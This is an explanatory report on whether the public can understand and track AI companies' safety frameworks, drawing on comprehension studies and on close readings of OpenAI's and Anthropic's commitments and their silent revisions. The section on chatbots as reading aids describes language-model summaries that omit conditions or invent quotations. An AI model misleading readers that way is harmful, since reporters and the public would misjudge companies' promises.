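| Online shop's terms | A link to the terms | Put the full terms in a scrolling box | Up 26% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | A summary paragraph and a link | Added pop-up explanations as people filled in a form | Up 9% |
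| Social media privacy policy | The full text, about 1,900 words | Added icons throughout | Down 8% |
| Mobile phone contract | The full text, 1,440 words | Cut it to about 700 words | No significant change |
| Room-sharing site's terms | The full text, with a reading grade of 13 | Rewrote it at grade 8.5 | No significant change |

The successful changes put information in front of people who would otherwise not have seen it. When the comparison group had only a link, most people never clicked it; in the price comparison trial, about 10% opened the full policy. When everyone already had the whole document on the screen, nothing the team tried raised the overall score. The trials of the shortened contract and the simpler wording were large enough that their margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about 7%.

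The result for simpler wording seems to contradict the research on contracts, in which plain English raised non-lawyers' recall by a fifth to a third. The starting texts probably explain much of the difference. The contract passages were full of interrupted sentences and rare words, while the room-sharing terms were ordinary commercial prose with somewhat long sentences. Rewriting helps most when the original is very badly written, which is probably true of a minority of sentences in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's 58-word definition of which models its risk reports cover.

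Education may matter too. Among the 599 participants with the fewest qualifications, the simpler wording raised scores by 17%. The Behavioural Insights Team advises caution here, because its researchers looked for this effect only after seeing the main results, and the effect disappeared when they included people with A-levels. In *What did I sign?*, an earlier experiment on contracts, plain English helped readers regardless of their experience with language.

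Labels have also produced mixed results. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) compared conventional privacy policies with standardised formats modelled on food nutrition labels. In an online study of 764 people, readers found information faster and more accurately with the standardised formats. But *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplified notices, including a warning label, had little or no effect on people's understanding of how a company would use their intimate personal information, or on their willingness to share it.

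Kelley's participants had to look things up, a task that suits a table with the same rows for every company. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants were deciding whether to share information, and people in that position often have little interest in the notice. Journalists and legislative staff who consult a safety framework are more like Kelley's participants, since they usually arrive with a question. A standard table of each company's thresholds, required safeguards and conditions for stopping would probably help them, but it might do little for someone who comes across it while signing up for a chatbot.

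A label also depends on companies having comparable practices to report. A privacy label can have a yes-or-no row for "shares data with advertisers". For "stops development if a model is too dangerous", an accurate entry for OpenAI would have to specify the level of danger, describe the halt and give the condition for ending it.

Summaries can also reduce what readers learn about the points they leave out. In the mobile phone trial, a seven-point table at the top of the shortened contract raised scores by 7% on the questions it answered and lowered them by 7% on the others. It also made people trust the company more. If a developer summarized its own framework, readers would learn more about the promises it wanted to advertise and might learn less about the exceptions. It would therefore be better for an independent group to write the summary.

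People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. Every shortened version of the phone contract made readers more confident, but none significantly raised their overall scores. In the price comparison trial, how well people thought they had understood was almost unrelated to how well they had (a correlation of 0.02). *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* found that readers rated simplified medical texts as easier, but only one of five true-or-false questions afterwards showed a significant gain, from 52% to 78% correct. That gain is doubtful, because the group with the simplified text had led by the same 26 points on that question before reading anything.

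This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask readers whether a document is clear. Readability scores are no substitute for testing comprehension either. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, 749 internet users answered questions about six companies' policies, which ranged from unusually readable to challenging. They did no better on the policies with better readability scores.

### Language models as reading aids

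A reader who gets stuck on a safety framework can now ask a chatbot to explain it. Its advantages over a plain-language summary are that the reader chooses the questions and can ask for as much background as they need. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler use in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. More than 4,500 people read either an original text or a version simplified by one of Google's language models, then answered multiple-choice questions. Across 31 texts, the simplified versions raised the share of correct answers by about four percentage points. The gain was nearly 15 points for medical research and much smaller for law and computer science.

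Readers may not notice when a model's explanation is worse than a person's. In *Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people health summaries written by language models or by humans. Readers rated the two about equally for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness to the source, but understood significantly more from the human-written ones. Current models are considerably more capable than those in either experiment and may well write better summaries, but a reader who sees only the summary still can't tell what it leaves out.

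A summary of a safety commitment can mislead by omitting one condition. Suppose a chatbot reports that OpenAI will halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level, but leaves out the condition for ending the halt. A reporter who relied on that summary could wrongly accuse the company of breaking its promise by resuming work. Readers can ask the chatbot for the exact sentence and search for it in the original, which takes a minute and requires no expertise. This check will expose an invented quotation, but it won't reveal an exception on another page.

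Chatbots can also make an undefined term seem more definite than it is. If a reader asks what "acceptable" risk means in OpenAI's governance framework, a model could offer a reasonable interpretation based on other industries, but OpenAI has not committed itself to that interpretation. It is better to ask whether the document defines the term, and where. It also makes sense to ask models from two developers, since the company that made the promise may have built one of them.

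### Three obstacles to understanding

These experiments point to three separate reasons why someone might fail to understand a safety commitment, and each has a different remedy.

Bad writing is the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic could break its 58-word sentence into a short list, and put the date that sentence refers to next to the list, without changing what it promises. The research on contracts suggests that readers, including specialists, would then understand and remember more.

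Simplifying a policy's sentences doesn't give readers the background knowledge they lack, such as what RAND's SL4 means when Anthropic refers to it. They need an explanation, whether from a glossary, a specialist or a chatbot. The company can provide one without changing its policy, but the document will be longer.

The remaining obstacle is wording that doesn't specify what a developer must do. If Anthropic replaced "significant effort" with "we will try hard", readers still couldn't tell what conduct would break the promise. A glossary would help only if it set a minimum, such as a budget or a deadline, but that would be a new commitment, which only the company can make.

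An experiment could show why a given passage is hard to understand. Researchers would describe a case, such as a model that could help someone kill 200 people, and ask participants whether the framework allows the model's release. One group of non-experts would read the original passage, another a plain version, and a third the plain version with a glossary. A group of specialists would also read the original. If the plain version raised scores, the original wording was an obstacle, and if the glossary raised them further, readers had lacked background knowledge. If the specialists disagreed even after checking the text together, the researchers would have no agreed answer to score against, and the company would have to explain what it meant.

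## Close readings of what the commitments require

A reader can understand every word of a commitment and may still not know how much it obliges the developer to do. To work this out, researchers do a close reading, going through the document clause by clause and asking whom each clause binds, what triggers it and who can set it aside. They can't judge how binding a clause is from its verb alone. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but only if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". These conditions make the promise almost as hard to break as a statement that OpenAI "may" consult experts.

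### Sorting clauses by strength

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenAI's framework using affordance theory, a method from the study of designed objects that examines what an object lets different people do. Jenny Davis, a sociologist and co-author of the paper, had developed a version of the theory that grades how strongly an object encourages or discourages an action.

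The scale has four steps. A text allows an action if it leaves the choice open, and encourages the action if it makes it easier or more attractive. It requests an action if it asks for it but leaves a way to avoid it, and demands the action if there is no way to avoid it. "Refuse" is the counterpart of "demand" for actions that the text rules out. For example, a speed-limit sign requests that drivers slow down, since they can ignore it, while a locked barrier refuses to let them through.

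Coggins and colleagues first compared the risks that the framework covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework merely allows OpenAI to evaluate its models for 18 of the categories. It requests research on three, and some evaluation for the other three, including cyberattacks and weapons.

They then classified the clauses on decision-making by their effect on three parties: the CEO, the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. The framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates.

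| Clause in the 2025 framework | Effect, according to Coggins and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the advisory group | Requests that the CEO alone decide who evaluates risks |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from the board committee | Allows the CEO to reject safety advice; requests that the CEO answer to the committee |
| Leadership can make decisions without the group | Allows the CEO to bypass evaluations; refuses the group any power to block this |
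| The board "may reverse a decision" | Requests intervention when necessary |
| OpenAI removes the terms "low" and "medium" | Encourages deployment of models at the old Medium level |

Coggins and colleagues found no clause that requires an evaluation of any risk, for two reasons. First, the CEO chooses the evaluators, sets their budget and can decide without them, and only the board can reverse the CEO's decision. Second, nothing outside the company forces anyone to follow the framework, which they call "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

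### How well the findings hold up

The finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing depends heavily on the definition of "demand". OpenAI states that before deployment "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests. The sentence contains no "may" or "where feasible", and the framework's examples of covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Most readers would correctly take this as a promise. It still counts as a request on the scale because the CEO could ignore it. By that standard, hardly any voluntary policy could demand anything of a company's CEO.

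The classification of the bypass clause supports the same conclusion. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework refuses the advisory group any power to block the CEO, although the same PDF supposedly can't demand anything. The two cases differ in who has power inside OpenAI, since the CEO appoints the group, and a reader who looked only at the verbs would miss this. The paper is therefore better evidence about who can override the promises than about how firmly OpenAI worded them.

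Classifying the Medium level as "encouraged" is harder to defend. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the first frameworks, points out that the 2023 framework already let OpenAI deploy models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI gave itself no new permission when it dropped the label, so "allows" would be more accurate.

Coggins and colleagues also found that the framework allows the CEO to deploy still more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The paper quotes these conditions in an endnote but omits them from its list of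 key findings.

Coggins and colleagues state that the CEO co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement of its original members, so a reporter should check the current membership before repeating the claim. They also do not report testing whether different readers would classify the clauses the same way.

The text they analysed is still the relevant one, since OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision it promised in August 2026. The law has changed, however. The Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce under SB 53, also states that models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. If OpenAI skipped them, the state could seek a penalty. The commitment might still not be a demand in the strictest sense, because the company could pay the penalty and carry on.

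The governance framework still lets OpenAI decide what the tests contain. OpenAI suggests that for harmful manipulation, monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before release. A regulator could much more easily show that OpenAI ran no tests than that it ran the wrong ones.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, a criticism that doesn't depend on who runs the company. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is fair to say of the promise that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" risk, but not of the promise to run tests.

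### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed an earlier rubric in 2024 for grading frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, such as robustness, but they did not grade any frameworks with it. Stelling and colleagues wanted criteria specific enough to show a company which practices it lacked.

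The researchers settled on 65 weighted criteria. Some concern how much risk a company will accept, which it should express as a probability and a severity of harm. Others concern pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a model's ability and one for how effective its safeguards must be once it reaches that ability. Others cover management, such as whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, their reasoning, suggestions for improvement and quotations from the framework, so a reader who doubts a score can check the text behind it.

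Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
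| Identification (finding and modelling risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The weakest areas included the search for unknown risks, where most companies scored close to zero because they test for a fixed list of dangers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

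Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. This supports the more modest version of Coggins and colleagues' finding, since a different team reading eleven more frameworks also found it unclear who decides.

The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company keeps 18% of its promises. A framework also loses points for subjects it leaves out, so the score doesn't mean that 82% of the text is vague either. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since the study, so a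 journalist should not quote the 34% as a description of the current text.

### Would several observers agree?

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends defining thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. This is a useful test for a threshold. If outsiders have seen everything the company has and still disagree with it, the threshold needs better wording, but if they disagree because they haven't seen its test results, they need access to those results.

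Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, pairs this recommendation with the criticism that frameworks are too vague for outsiders to verify. Much of his case comes from other researchers. One example of vague wording is OpenAI's 2023 threshold for weapons, which a model met if it gave people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance". The Federation of American Scientists argues that reasonable people would probably disagree about what this phrase covers, and about what Anthropic meant by a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse.

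Neither source reports an experiment in which several assessors independently judged the same evidence. The claim that the thresholds fail the test is therefore an inference from their wording. The inference is reasonable, because readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms in widely different ways even though the IPCC defines them.

OpenAI's 2025 wording is better. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI defines the baseline as the tools available in 2021 and a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Observers no longer have to guess at either, but they could still disagree about "meaningful". The High threshold for self-improvement is less definite. A model reaches it if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career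 research engineer assistant", and the framework includes no method for measuring this.

OpenAI also has thresholds that would probably pass the test. For each automated evaluation, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. Two observers who knew the threshold and the model's score would agree on whether the model had crossed it. But the main text of the framework doesn't give these figures, and crossing a threshold doesn't determine the final decision. That rests on a "holistic judgment", which observers with identical evidence could disagree about.

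OpenAI's verdict on Astra changed from "cannot rule out" on August 7 to Critical on September 1, after it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations. Observers on the two dates would have had different information, so the change doesn't show that the threshold is ambiguous.

Pistillo proposes replacing the current thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model might need to find a flaw in a network's software before it could break in unaided. Observers are more likely to agree on whether a model can do a small, definite task than on whether it gives "meaningful assistance". Standards bodies would draw up a common list of these capabilities, which would also let readers compare companies.

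He acknowledges that experts might never agree on the list, that new models might make it outdated, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. He proposes starting with the skills that experts already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and standardising the list later. Even a partial list would give outsiders something definite to look for. But if experts were wrong about which skills are indispensable, a model could become dangerous without triggering any of the listed warnings.

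### Two commitments and what would break them

The table sets out what would show a breach of two commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | Publishing results | Halting at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI commits to | Releasing its test results and its reasons for deployment | Halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| What triggers it | A "major deployment" | A model reaches a Critical threshold |
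| Who decides whether the trigger has occurred | OpenAI, but the public can see the launch | OpenAI, using internal evidence |
| Observation that would show a breach | A flagship model is on sale, and OpenAI has published no results for one of its three risk categories | OpenAI judged a model Critical and kept developing it before specifying the safeguards |
| Where to find the evidence | OpenAI's website | Dated records of training, test results and decisions |

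A reporter could check the publication commitment in an afternoon by opening a flagship model's system card and looking for results on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement. If a category were missing, OpenAI might reply that the launch was not "major", but that would be hard to maintain for a flagship. It might also point out that it may redact or summarise results, but that doesn't cover publishing nothing about a category. The framework sets no deadline for publication, unlike SB 53's rule on transparency reports.

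The evidence needed to check the halt commitment depends on which sentence of OpenAI's framework the reader applies. The halt clause, in the table of thresholds, requires only that the safeguards be "specified". Elsewhere, the framework says Critical systems require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". A written plan could satisfy the halt clause without satisfying this second sentence, which requires working safeguards. Someone alleging a breach should quote both sentences and explain which one OpenAI's conduct contradicted.

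The date of the trigger is also open to argument. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it did the same with Astra, the trigger date was around August 7 rather than September 1. But that statement describes past conduct and appears in a different document, so it would support an allegation but not prove it.

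News reports can further change the test that readers apply. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards in place, as the framework required. The framework's table instead calls for a halt until safeguards are specified. A reader who judged OpenAI by the Axios summary would be too lenient about the pace of development and too strict about the safeguards.

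Some sentences can turn out to be wrong without the company breaking a commitment. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still using that version when it announced that Astra had reached that level. Anyone can confirm this from public documents, but "expect" introduces a forecast, not a promise. A reporter could fairly write that OpenAI did not update the framework when it expected to, but not that it broke a promise by failing to do so.

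### The case against exact thresholds

Developers have a serious argument for leaving thresholds loose: nobody yet knows enough to set them precisely. In its first policy, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, Anthropic warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of testing for misuse. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory" and likely to change, except those for self-improvement.

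The Federation criticises the frameworks for being underspecified, but it also gives a fuller version of the argument against setting precise figures. It says researchers lack good evidence on how likely the harms are, so figures fixed today may soon be obsolete. Staff might also tick boxes instead of judging for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 80% on a hacking test. A dangerous model might score 70% because the testers hadn't given it the right tools, and a harmless one might score 90% because its training data contained similar questions. If the company relied on the score alone, it could release the dangerous model and hold back the harmless one. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it.

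This is a good reason not to base every decision on one number, but it doesn't explain most of the vagueness that close readers have found. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the best practices of all twelve companies combined reach only 39% in risk analysis, which depends most on the science. In governance they reach 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies don't need better science to appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit or state who can veto a launch, and some of their competitors already have such provisions. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis may need practices that are still being developed.

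A company can also be exact about its response when it is unsure about the danger. In August 2026, while it was still investigating Astra, OpenAI described a new rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. "Expected" is weaker than "required", but the time limit is definite enough for an investigator with access to the records to check.

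A rule that includes numbers still needs careful wording. OpenAI applies the monitoring to "all RL training and evaluations involving tools" for models at least as capable as one called Sol. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The phrase "involving tools" could limit both the training and the evaluations, or only the evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning on such models, which is the second reading. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by adding a few words, without any progress in the science of risk.

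Companies could also keep their flexibility but let outsiders see when they use it. OpenAI's clause on competitors already works this way, since the company may adjust its safeguards only if it publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI could do the same with its indicative thresholds. It could publish the scores that trigger a closer look, keep the right to decide that a model is safe anyway, and give its reasons each time. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether each decision was right, but they could count how often the company judged a model safe despite its score. The main drawback is that a company might train its models to stay just under a published score, so it would have to change the tests regularly.

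Flexibility also creates a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists points out that safeguards can be costly, so a developer has a reason to interpret an ambiguous threshold in its own favour. Developers have also loosened some thresholds when revising their frameworks. One remedy, which needs no new science, is to require companies to treat a threshold as crossed whenever they can't rule it out. OpenAI reports having done this in the past, but that doesn't commit it to doing so again. A binding rule would cause more false alarms and delay some harmless models, and the company would bear that burden instead of leaving the public to bear the risk.

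## Whether readers can tell when a commitment changes

A close reading applies to only one version of a document, and Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A reporter who had worked out what version 2.2 required would need to know what had changed before relying on that reading a year later. The obvious place to look is the developer's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog at the back of the document, a blog post, or a redline (a copy of the new text with every edit marked). Zhu measured how many changes a reader would miss by relying on those accounts.

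### How the study counted changes

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, including nine files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Five developers had published only one version, so the study compares versions from the other seven. It covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions and 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the later version of a pair.

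A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, whom it binds, how firmly it binds them, what the company must disclose or what follows from a test result. For example, changing "will" to "aim to" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

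| Result | What changed | What the developer's account said |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta's rule for models at its "high" risk level went from not releasing them to releasing them with sufficient safeguards | The changelog gave both the old rule, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | The changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction |
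| Silent | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with an optional clause on outside evaluation | None of the changelog's twelve items mentioned it |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

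Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety policy when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its account of the update, it fully announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and left out 27. A reader relying on that account would have had no warning of 31% of the changes (the lenient rate) and would have had to compare the two versions to understand 67% (the strict rate, which also counts partly announced changes).

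### What the accounts left out

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Google DeepMind's most recent revision had the lowest strict rate, at 48%, and Microsoft's had the highest, at 86%.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In June 2026 it removed one of the few limits in any framework that a non-expert could have checked, a commitment to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version refers instead to general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

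In 2025, Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI research less precise by removing the "2x" figure. This change counts as partly announced. The company's post said that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous abilities, which would lead most readers to expect a more precise threshold. The same edit changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". On a plain reading, the threshold no longer covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research but that nobody has yet used that way.

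Longer accounts were not noticeably better at identifying changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and identified a third of the changes, while Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision identified half of them in 358 words. Accounts that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates (correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for length), but eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

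Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, and if these are counted as changes, the share falls to just under half. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share of changes to existing commitments falls from three-quarters to 70%.

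On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed. Zhu does not treat this as evidence of concealment, because the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

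Most of the nine files that companies replaced without changing the label contained trivial corrections, such as the spelling of a contributor's name, but Meta's replacement changed which models its framework covered. In February 2025, version 1.1 covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. By late March, a file with the same version number covered only models that exceeded existing ones. Two readers could therefore have quoted version 1.1 correctly and disagreed about which models it covered.

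Developers can also withdraw old versions. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and similar laws, has a changelog describing four versions. When Zhu collected the texts, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts them, so readers could see the company's description of its changes but could not check it against the earlier versions.

### How far to trust the figures

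Zhu used a Claude model, made by Anthropic, for the first round of coding and then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Other checks used more Claude models, and no other person coded the changes independently. The assessment of disclosures by Anthropic and its competitors therefore relied partly on Anthropic's own products. Zhu published the passages and the reasons for the codes, so a sceptic could test for bias.

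The coders agreed much better on whether a change was material than on whether the company had announced it. Two models recoded a sample of fifty entries, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. The last two scores are below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements behind them were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

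The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that accounts fail to identify most changes is therefore more robust than the finding that they leave out 30% entirely.

For non-experts, even the strict rate may be too low, because the study defines "announced" generously. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to delete model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in some circumstances, and Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0. In its post, the company did not mention deletion, but said that the revised policy aimed for "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counted the removal as announced because the post named the kind of commitment and the direction of the change. Few lay readers would have worked out from that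 phrase that the deletion commitment had been removed.

Counting each section of a framework once, however many of its commitments changed, lowers the strict rate to 49%.

### What happened to Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known change in the study is to Anthropic's promise to pause. In its first policy, the company committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures. In the corresponding passage of the October 2024 version, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company could defend that statement, because version 2.2 still had a clause on pausing training until a particular security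 standard was in place.

The promise also had an exception in a footnote, which Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The exception originally applied only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version of the policy on, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund write that many people still took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

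Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams:

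- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise then lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

An outsider would find it very hard to show that either situation had arisen. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its judgement.

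Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post on the same day, writing that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The company also wrote that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In the policy itself, it argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

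Anthropic's post does not contain the word "pause", but journalists reported the change with help from the company's executives and directors. A day later, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened by reporting that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. It quoted a board member, as well as an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". News readers therefore learned the most important point more directly than readers of the company's post.

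The coverage was less reliable on the details. Semafor wrote that under the old policy Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that AI would be safe. Anthropic had actually promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", a lower standard than certainty, and the footnote weakened that promise further. Smaller changes are harder to cover in a news story. Anthropic also dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework. Zhu found neither change in the company's account.

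Observers disagree about whether the revision was a breach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. The Future of Life Institute has also criticised companies for weakening their pause pledges. Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow. They note that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place. "Withdrew its commitment" is safer wording for a reporter than "broke its commitment", which suggests that Anthropic acted against the policy while it was in force, though the difference may not reassure someone who had relied on the promise.

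Nine months later, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The report doesn't show that the old commitment was back, though readers could easily conclude that it was. The report concerns general release, while the clause in version 2.2 concerned training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, describes the company's actions as voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that freedom doesn't oblige it to start or continue a pause.

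### The AI Policy Watchtower

Readers can learn of changes without depending on the companies to report them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a public dashboard that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It also records alleged violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of its cases and links to a fuller analysis of each.

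A watchdog can notice changes that readers would miss by comparing two versions of a policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of using its existing policy to meet the law. Gallagher argues that the new document is much less detailed, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and that the law therefore did not cover Anthropic's more detailed promises. Comparing versions of the existing policy would not have revealed this, because its text had not changed.

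The Watchtower is better for finding changes than for judging how common they are. Zhu notes that it has no defined measure and that there is no report of whether different people would classify an edit the same way. The Midas Project also campaigns for stronger rules, and its summaries can simplify. For example, Gallagher describes Anthropic's old policy as requiring the company to add safeguards "or pause", without mentioning the footnote. A journalist can use an entry as a lead but should read both versions of the document before writing.

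### Redlines and lists of changes

SB 53 already requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework, and the EU Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why a framework has changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general description. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five since. There is no sign of improvement so far, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference.

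Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would be simpler, because software can produce one and nobody at the company has to decide what to include. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Zhu traced Anthropic's next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, to test how much a redline adds. The redline had 15 blocks of edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine made five material changes, of which four weakened a commitment and one added something new. The redline showed all five changes, but Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and only partly announced another. Anthropic did not explain anywhere whether those two changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

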